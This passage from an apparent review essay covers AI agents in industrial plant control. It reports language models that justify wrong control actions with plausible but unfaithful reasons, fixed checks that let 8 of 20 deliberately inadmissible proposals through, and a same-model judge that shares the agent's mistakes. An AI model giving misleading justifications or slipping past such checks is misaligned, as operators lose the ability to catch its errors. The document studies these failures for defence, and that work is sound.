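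The researchers selected steps where the program had moved generation in the wrong direction, even though its own planner ranked an action in the opposite direction higher. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of 20 such actions, and Gemini justified 19 of 20. The models described the mistakes as saving costs, smoothing demand or following the forecast. The numbers in these explanations were correct, so an operator who checked them against the display would have found nothing wrong.

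The prompt partly explains these rates. It asked why the program had chosen the action, which implies there was a good reason, and told the model to focus on practical implications and "not the math". The 20 cases for each model came from about eight days of data, and Raval and colleagues don't know exactly how those cases were selected. The models are old by 2026 standards. The rates shouldn't be applied to other systems, but many designers would write a similar prompt without expecting this problem.

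More fundamentally, the program chose actions by scoring each option, but the language model never received the scores and had to guess at the reason. A better language model couldn't fix this flaw in the setup. An explainer should at least receive the ranking that produced the choice. Raval and colleagues suggest having the explainer compare the chosen action with the next-best one, much like a contrastive explanation, but they haven't tested this.

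In another test, the program received false demand readings that were 600 MW too high for ten steps. Its estimate drifted by up to 490 MW, and none of the 30 explanations from the three models flagged a problem. The explanations accurately reported the program's estimate, but that estimate was wrong. This evidence is limited because the program's normal error was about 400 MW and a simple statistical alarm might have missed the drift too.

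### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

A controller trained by reinforcement learning usually gives no reasons at all. Its policy is often a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into a setpoint or valve position. Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, distinguish between models that people can read directly and "post-hoc" methods, which explain a model that people can't read. Three post-hoc methods are common for learned controllers:

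- Feature importance estimates which readings had the most influence on an action.
- A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that engineers fit to the controller's behavior and read in its place.
- A summary shows people selected episodes of the controller at work, like the driving clips in Menkes and colleagues' experiment.

None of these methods supplies the goals, beliefs and preferences that an execution trace contains. A controller may open a valve because, during training, doing so led to more reward an hour later. Feature importance can show that the choice depended on reactor temperature, but not what future outcome made the action valuable. A surrogate may match the controller closely in normal operation but differ from it in abnormal situations, for which there is little data. A summary helps an operator predict what the controller will do, but it does not explain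 any particular decision.

The alternative is to train a controller that people can read. Heider and colleagues recommend learning classifier systems, which learn a finite set of if-then rules. They use these systems to predict product quality from past data, although researchers originally intended them for reinforcement learning. When a rule recommends a machine setting, the software can display the rule, its expected error and the past examples that produced it.

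An operator can learn a lot from this, especially from the expected error, because a model may be reliable in one part of its range and poor in another. But accuracy may require hundreds of rules, or conditions too complicated to follow. Like MYCIN's tetracycline rule, a learned rule also leaves out why it works.

### Checking the action

If an agent's stated reasons are unreliable, the plant can still check its proposed action. *ADMITBench* (2026) recommends judging an industrial agent's action separately from the diagnosis that led to it. An agent may correctly identify a leaking drum but propose an action that empties it faster, or misdiagnose the fault but propose a harmless action. The checker decides whether the action is admissible, given the evidence, the state of the plant and the agent's authority.

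Vyas and Mercangöz compare several kinds of check in OperAItor, their simulated chemical plant. Its reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. The hydrogen leaves through a vent, and the liquid goes to a ten-tray distillation column that separates the acetone. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms, five pairs of duty and standby pumps, and 11 interlocks, six of which stop the plant.

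The agent can propose up to three commands at a time from a short list:

- change the setpoint of a control loop, within fixed limits;
- change the rate of fresh feed;
- start a standby pump;
- operate auxiliary equipment, such as emergency cooling;
- do nothing.

The agent can also acknowledge alarms and ask to reset some interlocks. It can't retune a controller or write directly to a valve. The list of permitted actions is itself a strong check, because it rules out many dangerous actions whatever the model writes.

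Every proposal must include a justification. Software first confirms that the commands are valid and within range, and then one of five configurations decides whether to carry them out:

1. No validation: the plant carries out the first valid proposal.
2. Language-model judge: a second call to the same model reviews the proposal and the evidence.
3. Digital twin: a copy of the simulated plant runs the proposal for 30 minutes to see whether it restores normal operation.
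4. Fixed checks: ordinary code tests the proposal against written requirements, using a framework called ADMIT.
5. Fixed checks with projection: the proposal must also pass a 30-minute simulation.

If a check rejects a proposal, the agent can revise it, up to a maximum of four attempts. If all four fail, the system takes no new action. The exception is the digital-twin configuration, which may still carry out the best available action if that is better than doing nothing.

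#### What the fixed checks examine

The fixed checks treat the agent's justification as a set of claims to verify. The agent must fill in a structured record that cites its evidence, names the hazard and lists the procedural steps it has checked. The software tests whether the record is complete, whether the cited evidence exists in a log of plant data, whether the record identifies the right hazard, and whether the agent is authorized to take the action in the current operating mode. The model's own diagnosis doesn't count as evidence. To change a setpoint, for example, the agent must cite relevant readings and confirm that the loop is in automatic and that the measurement has been verified.

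These checks don't ensure that the explanation is faithful. An agent could choose a pump because of the old shift log, then cite real evidence for the choice and pass the checks. But the operator would still know that the cited evidence exists and that the action met the written requirements, which a fluent explanation alone can't establish.

The projection adds a test of consequences. For each monitored variable, it calculates a margin that is 1 at the normal value and 0 at the protective limit. For a variable $s$ with an upper limit $L$,

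$$m = \frac{L - s}{L - s_{\text{normal}}}$$

The software finds the smallest margin that any variable reaches during the 30 minutes. It rejects a proposal if a variable would cross a limit, or if the smallest margin would be more than 0.2 below the one from doing nothing.

The column's normal pressure is 1.0 bar and its limit is 1.35 bar. Suppose pressure is the variable closest to its limit, and would peak at 1.14 bar if the agent did nothing. The margin would be $0.21/0.35 = 0.6$. A proposal that let the pressure reach 1.20 bar would have a margin of 0.43 and pass, but one that let it reach 1.25 bar would have a margin of 0.29 and fail, even though 1.25 bar is below the limit.

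### Results in 20 fault scenarios

Vyas and Mercangöz tested these configurations in 20 scenarios, ten with one fault and ten with two or three. The faults included pump failures, a biased pressure sensor, a heater stuck at full output and a leaking drum. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop.

Under the first of two decision schedules, GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes for as long as the software detected a fault. Under the second, all four models decided at the start of a fault and again only if a new high-priority alarm or pump failure occurred. The table gives the number of plant stops out of 20.

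| Model and schedule | No validation | Language-model judge | Digital twin | Fixed checks | Fixed checks with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

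Under the event-driven schedule, agents on the first three models reduced the stops from 18 to 7 each without validation. Vyas and Mercangöz emphasize that validated agents on the same models reduced them to between 5 and 8. The 12 validated configurations averaged 6.8 stops, with nine at 7, two lower and one higher. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from having an agent that could use the command list, often just to start a standby pump.

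The checks made more difference when GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly. In one scenario, the hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity. The agent without validation kept cutting the feed and changing the pressure setpoint, which upset the column downstream. The plant stopped after the vent fault had ended. The agent with a language-model judge did the same. The action selected using the digital twin kept the plant running. The two schedules also used different methods of diagnosis and feedback, so the number of decisions may not be the only reason for the difference.

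In another scenario, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column leaked. GPT-5 nano, acting without validation, lowered the drum's level setpoint, so the controller withdrew more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without an agent. The digital twin instead selected a lower feed rate and a higher temperature setpoint at the top of the column, which reduced the flow that the column drew from the drum. The plant kept running until the leak ended.

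#### Why the smallest model improved

For Llama 3.2 3B, fixed checks reduced the stops from 13 to 7, the largest improvement in the event-driven tests. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the agent did nothing without validation, but with fixed checks it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. Blocking bad actions can't by itself turn inaction into the right action, so something else in that configuration must also have helped.

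The structured record is a likely source of the benefit, since the agent had to link evidence to a particular command and got feedback from the checker on what was missing. The configuration also used a language model for planning, which other configurations may not have done. Vyas and Mercangöz say they can't separate these effects. A plant might get some of the same benefit from a better form for the agent to fill in.

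The language-model judge gave the worst result, with 15 stops. In the repeated-decision tests, it also approved some actions that preceded plant stops and rejected others that might have helped. The judge was the same model as the agent and may have shared its misunderstandings, so this kind of review is a weak substitute for independent approval.

More background information didn't reliably fix the underlying mistakes. In a smaller test on six difficult cases, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini received different combinations of extra information about the plant. In several trials, both models still suggested sending more liquid from the drum to the column when the drum was already draining.

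### Four faults that no single action could fix

In four scenarios, the condenser that turns the column's vapor back into liquid lost most of its cooling. Without intervention, the plant stopped between 9 and 13 minutes after the first fault. Separately, Vyas and Mercangöz used a program with access to the simulator's predictions to search a catalogue of permitted actions, including feed cuts, emergency cooling and standby pumps. No single action kept the plant within its limits.

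This doesn't prove that the plant was beyond saving, because the agent could propose three commands at once and a combination might have worked. But it does change how to judge the agents. In these cases, the search program escalated, referring the problem upwards instead of acting. The agents' command list included "do nothing" but no command for calling a person. A plant should add one, because an agent that runs out of useful actions can still give the operator several minutes' warning.

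### How far the results apply

The simulated plant was paused while the agent decided, which could matter more than any difference in the table. On the study's hardware, an average decision took 28 seconds for GPT-5 nano with fixed checks and 405 seconds for Mistral 7B with the digital twin. When the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, the plant stopped 414 seconds after the fault. If the simulation had kept running, an average decision by Mistral 7B with the digital twin would have ended only nine seconds before the plant stopped, even if the fault had been detected immediately.

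The digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant and started from the plant's true state. A real twin would have errors in its equations and would have to estimate the plant's state from imperfect sensors, so it might approve a harmful action or reject a good one. The results for both configurations with a twin are therefore optimistic. The fixed checks without a twin don't depend on its accuracy.

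Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination of model, check and scenario only once, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be chance. The improvement for Llama is harder to dismiss as chance. The plant is hypothetical, with modified chemistry and interlock limits that the researchers chose for the benchmark.

No human operator took part. The simulation's "shift operator" is a program that, once the faults have ended, sends a request every five minutes to reset any interlocks that are still active. The study doesn't compare the agents with a trained person or test how well a person would supervise them.

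### What a check can replace in human approval

An operator who approves a pump start does several jobs, one of which is to catch mistakes visible in the plant's data, such as an action outside the agent's authority or one that would overfill a drum. Software can do much of this checking, and it will apply the same rules during an alarm flood as in quiet periods. Routine, reversible actions that pass every check could then go ahead without asking the operator for approval.

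Even this narrower job needs more testing. In a separate trial of ADMIT, a program submitted a deliberately inadmissible proposal in each of the 20 scenarios. The checks blocked 12, including all four attempts to bypass a protective function, but let the other eight through. Vyas and Mercangöz caution that the rules show only whether an action complies with the encoded policy, not whether the policy is correct. *ADMITBench* likewise describes itself as a source of evidence for reviewers, not a way to approve a system for use.

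The operator may also know something that isn't in the data, for example that a standby pump listed as available has no coupling. An agent that proposes starting the pump can cite the listed status as evidence and pass the fixed checks, and a digital twin that uses the same status will predict that the flow recovers. Someone has to enter the missing fact, or a person who knows it has to see the proposal before the pump starts.

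Approval can also involve a choice that can't be made from the plant's data alone. For example, cutting the feed and starting a recently repaired pump may both pass the checks, but the operator may prefer to lose some production rather than risk the pump. Engineers can encode this preference if they anticipate it. Otherwise, someone responsible for the process should make the choice.

A check made before an action can't detect problems that arise once the action is under way. Qin and colleagues found that several methods of screening a robot's actions beforehand were about equally effective. Their own system also monitored actions during execution and detected 61.3 percent of the violations that arose then, while the screening methods detected none. A plant that removes an approval step should therefore keep monitoring the result and let the operator interrupt the action.

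The checks can help people judge the actions that still need their approval. An approval screen could put the verified readings, any failed check and the predicted effect above the model's own explanation.

### What industry documents describe

Heider and colleagues describe a planned assistant for REHAU, a chemical-industry company that makes plastic edge bands in Germany. The operators there control the pressure of melted plastic through eight adjustable parameters, and the assistant would learn which settings give good results. It could work at four levels:

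1. It predicts the quality that the operator's chosen settings will produce.
2. It suggests settings and predicts their quality.
3. It enters settings and asks the operator to confirm them.
4. It adjusts the settings automatically while the operator supervises.

The operator makes every change at the first two levels and can reject a change at the third. At the fourth, the operator would have to notice a problem and intervene. Heider and colleagues expect some parts of a production line to reach the higher levels sooner, particularly where mistakes do less damage and the sensors are good. REHAU staff described transparency as a central condition for trusting the assistant. The interviews in the 2022 paper took place before the final design, so the paper has no results from operators using the assistant.

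REHAU already had a simpler tool, in which an operator narrows down a defect step by step and sees common remedies with an estimate of how often each has worked. The operator then reports whether the remedy helped. Operators can easily understand where these estimates come from, which is harder with a learned model.

Vendors now make larger claims for language-model systems. In *Industry shifts from automation to reasoning*, an opinion article in Control Global, Jagadish Gattu describes systems that combine sensor data, work orders and operator notes, rank possible causes of a fault and recommend an action. Gattu is the chief executive of UptimeAI, which sells such software. He writes that engineers can "see the chain of logic" and the data behind it, and therefore trust the system.

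The article reports no plant trial, and it doesn't explain how an operator would correct the system or reject its advice. Showing the data sources is useful because an engineer can check them. The chain of logic needs more caution because Young's results suggest that it may omit what influenced the recommendation. A buyer could test this by running the same case several times with and without a single work order or operator's note. If the recommendation consistently changes but that item never appeared in the stated logic, the explanation has left out something that influenced the recommendation.

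## What experiments with operators show

The power to override an agent is useful only if the operator stops its bad actions and lets the good ones through. Suppose an agent proposes 18 actions and 6 of them are wrong. An operator who approves all 18 catches none of the errors. One who refuses all 18 catches every error but also blocks 12 good actions. Neither is telling good actions from bad ones, and a simple score for that ability is

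$$D = P(\text{override} \mid \text{bad action}) - P(\text{override} \mid \text{good action})$$

which is 0 for both of these operators and 1 for someone who never makes a mistake.

Many experiments measure satisfaction or acceptance instead of discrimination, the ability that $D$ measures. Satisfaction is whether people like an explanation or trust the system, and acceptance is how often they do what the system recommends. Neither is good evidence of discrimination, because a persuasive explanation of a bad action could raise both while making the operator worse at the job.

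### When people switch to manual control

In two papers from 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray studied how people choose between automatic and manual control. Their participants, who were not working plant operators, ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could control its pumps and heater by hand or leave them on automatic. The researchers introduced faults and repeatedly asked participants how much they trusted the automation. Trust fell after a fault and recovered only gradually.

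The 1994 paper added self-confidence, meaning how well participants thought they could control the plant by hand. Participants tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it was the other way round. They also differed in how much they favored manual control to begin with, and tended to stay in whichever mode they were already using.

If refinery operators behave similarly, they weigh their trust in the agent against their confidence in their own manual control, so an explanation that changes only their trust addresses half of the comparison. An operator may leave a faulty agent in charge because they haven't run the unit by hand for a year and doubt that they still can. Another may take over from an agent that is working well because they overestimate their skill. Practice in manual control, with honest feedback, should help both.

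An operator who is slow to regain trust in an agent may also keep manual control too long. If a broken sensor causes the agent to misjudge a pump on Monday, the operator may still be doing the agent's work by hand on Thursday, when the sensor has been fixed.

### Routine gains and failure costs

The largest body of evidence on over-reliance concerns automation in general. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments comparing degrees of automation. As automation took over more of the task, people performed better and had less work while it functioned properly, but they performed worse when it failed, and their situation awareness tended to decline. Both declines were most likely when the automation went from analyzing information to choosing the action.

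A reasoning agent is on the wrong side of that boundary because it is designed to choose procedures. A plant that installs one might therefore run better on nearly every shift but worse when the agent fails.

Keeping the operator partly involved may not be enough for them to understand the situation. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, an intermediate level of automation helped people notice what was happening but not understand it. An operator in this position could read out every alarm and still not realize that the agent was treating the wrong fault.

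### An agent that gives its reasons

Explanations might make an agent's failures less harmful by helping the operator notice when the agent is wrong. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested this in two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory, reported in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. The first had 60 participants aged 18 to 32, recruited from a University of Central Florida pool of students and local residents.

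Each participant supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulated city. In each of three half-hour missions, an agent called RoboLeader suggested six route changes, two of them wrong. Participants also got messages from a commander about whether the threats marked on their map were real or had cleared, so they had enough information to judge each suggestion. Meanwhile, they had to spot threats on camera feeds and answer questions about the situation.

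Wright and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of 20, which differed only in RoboLeader's messages:

- no reason, only a recommendation to change the route;
- a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb;
- a reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour or six hours.

The table gives the average results. The acceptance rates and $D$ are calculated from the first two rows.

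| Measure | No reason | Reason | Reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Good suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| All suggestions accepted | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Discrimination, $D$ | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Trust rating, 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Usability rating, 8 to 56 | 46.8 | 40.8 | 45.8 |

Giving participants a reason cut the number of bad suggestions they accepted by about two thirds (p = 0.001), a difference of a little over one standard deviation, which is large for this kind of experiment. Without a reason, participants accepted bad suggestions slightly more than half the time. Eight of the 60 participants accepted all six bad suggestions, and six of those eight were in the group that got no reasons.

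Giving reasons also added little to operators' decision time or workload. Average decision times were between 7.5 and 8.2 seconds in all three groups, and neither the questionnaires nor the eye tracker showed a significant difference in overall workload. Rejections of good suggestions didn't differ significantly either, so people who got reasons weren't simply rejecting more suggestions, good and bad alike.

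#### The best group trusted the agent least

The group that discriminated best gave the lowest trust and usability ratings. Its usability ratings were significantly lower than those of both other groups, but its trust ratings were significantly lower only than those of the group that also saw the report's age. A developer who used these questionnaires to choose among the three versions would have ranked the one that worked best last.

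The acceptance rate would have been just as misleading. A third of the suggestions were bad, so a perfect supervisor would have accepted 67 percent of them, the same rate as the group that was given reasons. The group without reasons accepted more, so a vendor who wanted high acceptance would have preferred that version.

#### Why one more number made people worse

The group that saw the reason plus one extra number, the age of the report, accepted more than twice as many bad suggestions as the group that saw only the reason (p = 0.016). Wright and colleagues think the number made the situation ambiguous. RoboLeader didn't indicate whether a report from four hours ago was still reliable, and participants had no rule for deciding. Many of them seem to have deferred to the agent.

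This group also scored higher than the group given only a reason on questions about the people and objects around the convoy (p = 0.019). Wright and colleagues suspect that watching their surroundings took its members' attention away from the route decisions. So one kind of situation awareness improved while decisions about the agent got worse. An operator can understand the general state of the plant well and still miss the fact that makes the agent's plan wrong.

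For a refinery, I think this is a reason to explain what an extra detail means rather than omit it. From "Tank level reading: 40 minutes old", the operator has to work out whether 40 minutes matters, whereas from "The tank level is too old to confirm that this transfer is safe", the operator learns what to check. This experiment didn't test that kind of message, but the wording removes the ambiguity that Wright and colleagues blame.

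### When operators can check for themselves

In the first experiment, the map showed threats on the current route but not on the route RoboLeader recommended. Wright and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 60 new participants, in which the map showed threats on both routes. RoboLeader's explanations were also longer, listing the events on each route and how it had weighed them.

Participants now accepted an average of 1.00 bad suggestions when given no reasons, 0.90 when given reasons, and 1.50 when given reasons and the age of the reports. These differences were not significant. The explanations could do little to reduce errors further, because even the people who got no reasons accepted fewer than a third as many bad suggestions as their counterparts in the first experiment. They also took about 11 seconds to reject a bad suggestion, up from 7.5.

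Wright and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the two experiments, so this comparison is weaker than the ones within each experiment. But the drop from 3.25 to 1.00 is about as large as the drop from giving reasons in the first experiment, so letting people see the alternative may be as useful as telling them why the agent prefers it.

For the standby pump with no coupling, a display could show the pump's maintenance permit next to the agent's proposal, so that the operator can check whether the pump is available. Ideally, it would also show what would happen if the agent cut the feed instead.

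The second experiment also weakens the case that more explanation makes people worse. The increase from 0.90 to 1.50 is in the same direction as before, but it is about half as large in standard deviations and could be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that one ambiguous detail did harm when people had little other information.

People also differed in how much they benefited from explanations, so one that works for the engineer who designed it may not work for every operator. In the first experiment, participants who did well on a test of mentally rotating cubes made much better route decisions than the others when they got reasons without the age of the report. In the second, people with a smaller working memory accepted somewhat more bad suggestions, though working memory explained only about 8 percent of the variation.

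### A decision aid in a simulated control room

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and has 80 alarms. Their 48 volunteers were mostly students, the majority of them taking master's degrees in chemical engineering. All had on-screen procedures for each alarm. Twenty-five also had an AI decision aid that named the likely fault and suggested what to do, while the other 23 worked without it.

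The aid combines a dynamic influence diagram with a reinforcement learning agent. The diagram links possible faults and actions to the probability and cost of what may happen over the next ten minutes. It recommends the action with the highest expected value, but gives settings only as a range. The agent then picks an exact setting, which the aid uses only if it falls inside the range. In one scenario, the diagram recommends a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic meters an hour and the agent picks 5.6.

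Participants faced three faults:

1. The automatic control of a tank's pressure fails, so the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
2. The tank's main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that takes time to start, and slow a pump in the meantime.
3. A temperature control fails and adjusting the cooling water doesn't solve the problem. The operator has to call the supervisor, who sends someone into the field, and keep the reactor from overheating until the repair is done.

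"Reaction time" here largely means the time until the participant switched a controller from automatic to manual, so the experiment measured how quickly people overrode a failed basic controller when another system advised them to. "Response time" is the time until they made the right adjustment. The table gives average times in seconds for groups of 21 people each.

| Scenario | Measure | Without the aid | With the aid | p |
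|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pressure control | Reaction | 276 | 107 | < 0.01 |
| | Response | 339 | 259 | 0.07 |
| 2. Nitrogen supply | Reaction | 267 | 63 | < 0.01 |
| | Response | 361 | 155 | < 0.01 |
| 3. Temperature control | Reaction | 190 | 117 | 0.14 |
| | Response | 788 | 680 | 0.08 |

In the first two scenarios, people with the aid took manual control around three minutes faster, which could matter a lot when a tank is losing pressure. But in the first scenario, the standard deviation for the group with the aid was 131 seconds, larger than the group's average, so some people must have been much slower than the average suggests.

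The benefit was least clear in the third scenario, where the aid's first suggestion didn't fix the problem. This may be chance, since the averages still favor the aid. Or an aid may help most with faults that its designers know how to fix from the control room.

#### Workload and situation awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the aid reduced workload, but their results support only part of that claim. Participants rated their workload on six scales, and the overall score didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59). Only frustration was significantly lower with the aid (p = 0.04 or 0.02, depending on the test). If the six scales were independent and the aid had no effect, at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 about a quarter of the time. Heart rates were also lower with the aid, but the difference was of borderline significance and came from only 31 people.

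The evidence that situation awareness suffered is stronger, although the two measures disagree. A questionnaire that participants filled in after each scenario showed no significant difference. On questions they answered while the scenario was running, the group with the aid scored significantly lower for monitoring, for intervention and overall, but not for planning. I give more weight to the questions asked during the task, because people who have lost track of a situation often don't know it and can't report it afterwards.

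Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, give a plausible reason for the loss. Their paper has most of the same researchers as the other one, and the same plant, faults and group sizes, so it is almost certainly a second analysis of the same experiment, not a replication. Eye tracking showed that people with the aid looked at its suggestions more than at the procedures. They also opened fewer of the detailed plant displays, which an operator can do without when a suggestion is correct but would need if it were wrong.

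The second analysis also raises doubts about the first. Abbas and colleagues summarize the experiment as showing that the aid increased situation awareness, but in their own results it was lower with the aid. They agree with Mietkiewicz and colleagues that people with the aid were faster, but report that the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. They also report that overall performance was better without the aid, while Mietkiewicz and colleagues report that it was better with it. The aid clearly made people faster at some tasks, but it is much less clear whether it left the plant in a better state.

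Among people who had the aid, those who followed its values more closely tended to score higher on the questions about the situation, as did those who said they understood the aid better. This is thin evidence that understanding an aid protects against over-reliance, because Abbas and colleagues looked for correlations above 0.4 among dozens of measures. With 25 people, a correlation of that size is right at the usual threshold for significance. Thirty measures would make 435 pairs, of which about 20 would pass that threshold by chance.

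#### Nobody tested bad advice

Abbas and colleagues treat the aid's suggested values as ideal and count any departure from them as the participant's error. This is reasonable if the advice is always good, but it means the experiment measured whether participants accepted advice, not whether they could tell good advice from bad. The results would look just as favorable for people who would have followed advice that led to an explosion.

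An earlier study, by Hsieh and colleagues in 2012, tested a decision aid for nuclear plants. According to Abbas and colleagues, the 32 graduate students who took part made 25 percent fewer errors with the aid and decided 25 percent faster. The study didn't measure situation awareness, so it can't show whether awareness fell as decisions got faster.

These designs would be easy to improve. Researchers could make a few of the suggestions wrong in ways that a careful operator could detect, as in the convoy study, and compare people with and without the aid. This would show whether the aid also makes people slower to notice a fault that it has misdiagnosed. Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend that operators use the aid when they are short of time and the ordinary procedures otherwise. That is sensible, but during an alarm flood, operators also have the least time to notice that the aid is wrong.

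### People like having controls

An operator may want control over an agent for reasons other than better results. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) studied this preference in *Controllable Complementarity*, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in which a person and an AI partner work together to put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it.

The researchers trained the AI partner by reinforcement learning with three adjustable weights, one each for adding onions, plating and delivering. Both players always get a reward of 1 when either delivers a dish. If the weight for delivering is $\omega$, the AI partner gets

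$$r = 1 + \omega$$

for a dish that it delivers itself, and 1 for a dish that the person delivers. At $\omega = 1$, delivering the dish itself earns twice as much. At $\omega = -1$ it earns nothing, so the partner does better to leave deliveries to the person. The weights varied at random during training, so a single partner learned to behave differently at each setting. People can then set each weight to "Discourage", "Neutral" or "Encourage".

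In the first experiment, 59 people recruited online played 45-second rounds with this partner and with a conventionally trained one, with the controls hidden. Teams with the new partner scored significantly higher in four of the five kitchens. This shows that making an agent adjustable needn't make it perform worse.

In the second experiment, McDonald and Gonzalez varied whether participants could see and use the controls. Participants rated their partner as more effective and enjoyable when they could control its behavior directly.

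These controls are closer to advice than to an override. Telling the partner to leave deliveries alone is much like setting a strategy preference in TRAC, and McDonald and Gonzalez cite Myers and Morley's 2001 work among their reasons for expecting people to want control. The experiment gives this expectation some support. But effectiveness ratings still measure satisfaction, and people may rate a partner more highly because they chose its settings, even if they chose badly.

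The preference could still matter in a plant, because operators who can't adjust an agent may turn it off. But the worst outcome in the game is an undelivered soup, so we can't infer from the results how much control people would want, or how well they would use it, when a wrong setting could damage equipment.

### From the laboratory to a plant

None of these experiments tested experienced operators at work. An experienced operator knows more facts that the agent lacks and should catch more of its errors, but may also be more confident in wrong habits. The sessions were also short, from rounds of under a minute to half-hour missions, while trust in a plant's agent would develop over months. NASA's life-support tests lasted months, but nobody measured whether the engineers intervened at the right times.

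The convoy experiment also paused while participants decided whether to accept a suggestion, whereas in a refinery the pressure can keep rising while the operator reads the explanation. Reasons added almost nothing to decision times in the first experiment, but they were only one line long, and the result may not hold for an explanation that fills a screen.

#### Rare errors

The biggest difference may be how often the agent is wrong. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A plant would hardly install an agent like that. Suppose instead that an agent is wrong once in 100 proposals, and that its operators do exactly as well as the best group in the first convoy experiment, overriding 81 percent of bad proposals and 9.2 percent of good ones. In 1,000 proposals, they would make

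$$10 \times 0.81 \approx 8 \text{ correct overrides} \quad\text{and}\quad 990 \times 0.092 \approx 91 \text{ mistaken ones}$$

so more than nine in ten overrides would be mistakes. In the experiment itself, about eight in ten were correct. The operators' discrimination is the same in both cases, and only the agent's error rate has changed.

Overriding is still worthwhile on average if stopping a bad action prevents more than about 11 times the harm that stopping a good one causes. That could easily be true of starting a pump that mechanics may have open, since wrongly blocking the start loses only a little production, but it is unlikely to be true of a small, reversible change to a setpoint. The calculation therefore supports asking operators to approve dangerous or irreversible actions and letting the agent carry out the rest on its own.

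Real operators wouldn't keep overriding at the same rates. After weeks of needless overrides, they would probably start to approve almost everything, making both mistaken and correct overrides less common. The convoy experiment doesn't show how far this would go, because its participants never had a long run of good suggestions.

#### Testing operators with wrong proposals

The experiments suggest that short reasons can help people reject bad suggestions, at least when they also have the facts to check them against. Information about the alternative action may help as much. A decision aid can make people much faster at handling faults that it diagnoses correctly, but it probably also makes them less aware of the plant. High trust ratings are not evidence that operators will catch the agent's mistakes, and in the convoy experiment, choosing a design by its trust ratings would have led to the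 wrong one.

Plant managers who want to know how well their own operators catch bad proposals have to test the operators, because ordinary operation would take too long to produce enough cases. Estimating the share of bad proposals that operators catch to within 10 percentage points, when the true share is about 80 percent, requires roughly 60 bad proposals. If the agent makes ten proposals per shift and one in 100 is wrong, collecting that many takes about 600 shifts.

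A training simulator can supply those cases much sooner. Trainers could insert wrong proposals into drills, record how operators respond to both good and bad proposals, and use the resulting $D$ to compare versions of the agent's display. They should put wrong proposals in only a few of the routine exercises, because operators who know that every drill contains one will be more suspicious than they are on an ordinary night shift.

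## Where autonomy and operator control conflict in a plant

Practice and better displays help operators judge an agent's proposals, but the automation's design can still leave them no good way to intervene, even when everyone understands the situation. Krebsbach and Musliner collected examples during more than a week of formal observation in refineries. They call the evidence anecdotal, so it shows how such conflicts arise but not how common they are.

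### Control that is either on or off

Advanced process control runs a unit close to its limits, where production is usually most profitable. Krebsbach and Musliner describe this as pushing the plant into the furthest "corners" of the range it optimizes over. They explain in their 1997 paper on AEGIS that in many upsets the advanced control software's model stops fitting the plant, and either the operator or the plant's own software then switches advanced control off.

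The operator then has the whole unit to run, just when it has the least room for error. If a variable is a distance $d$ from its limit and drifts towards it at a rate $r$, the operator has

$$t = \frac{d}{r}$$

before it gets there. Suppose a temperature is rising by 2 degrees a minute. If the unit had been running 20 degrees below the limit, the operator would have ten minutes. If the software had been holding it 4 degrees below, the operator would have two.

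A plant can respond by making the software keep a larger margin, but it then pays for that margin in every hour of normal operation. At \$50 an hour, the margin costs \$438,000 a year, so with ten upsets a year it has to save about \$44,000 per upset to break even. This is plausible in a refinery, where a single typing mistake can cost that much.

Another option is to return control in pieces, as AEGIS does with the steps of a procedure. The operator could take over the faulty part of the unit while the software continued to run the rest. This is harder for an optimizer than for a procedure, because an optimizer adjusts many setpoints together, and removing one changes the best values for the others. If ten modules can each be on or off, there are $2^{10} = 1024$ combinations, and engineers would have to decide which ones are safe.

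The software could also move the unit away from its limits before it hands over. It should do this with a simple move that engineers worked out in advance, such as reducing the feed. That would be safer than relying on its optimizing model, which has just stopped fitting the plant. The plant would lose some production, even in upsets that turned out to be minor.

### A temperature loop that can't be told about lost air

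When the riser in a cracking unit cools, its temperature loop opens the slide valve to add hot catalyst. The loop is designed for a constant air supply. In one abnormal situation that Krebsbach and Musliner studied, a faulty blower cut the combustion air by half. The riser temperature fell, so the loop added catalyst, which lowered the temperature further because there was so little air.

If $T$ is the riser temperature and $v$ is the valve opening, the loop works only while

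$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial v} > 0$$

and the loss of air reverses the sign. Suppose the setpoint is 980 degrees Fahrenheit and the temperature has dropped to 950. The loop opens the valve to correct an error of 30 degrees, the temperature falls to 945, and now there is an error of 35 degrees to correct. Every correction makes the next one larger.

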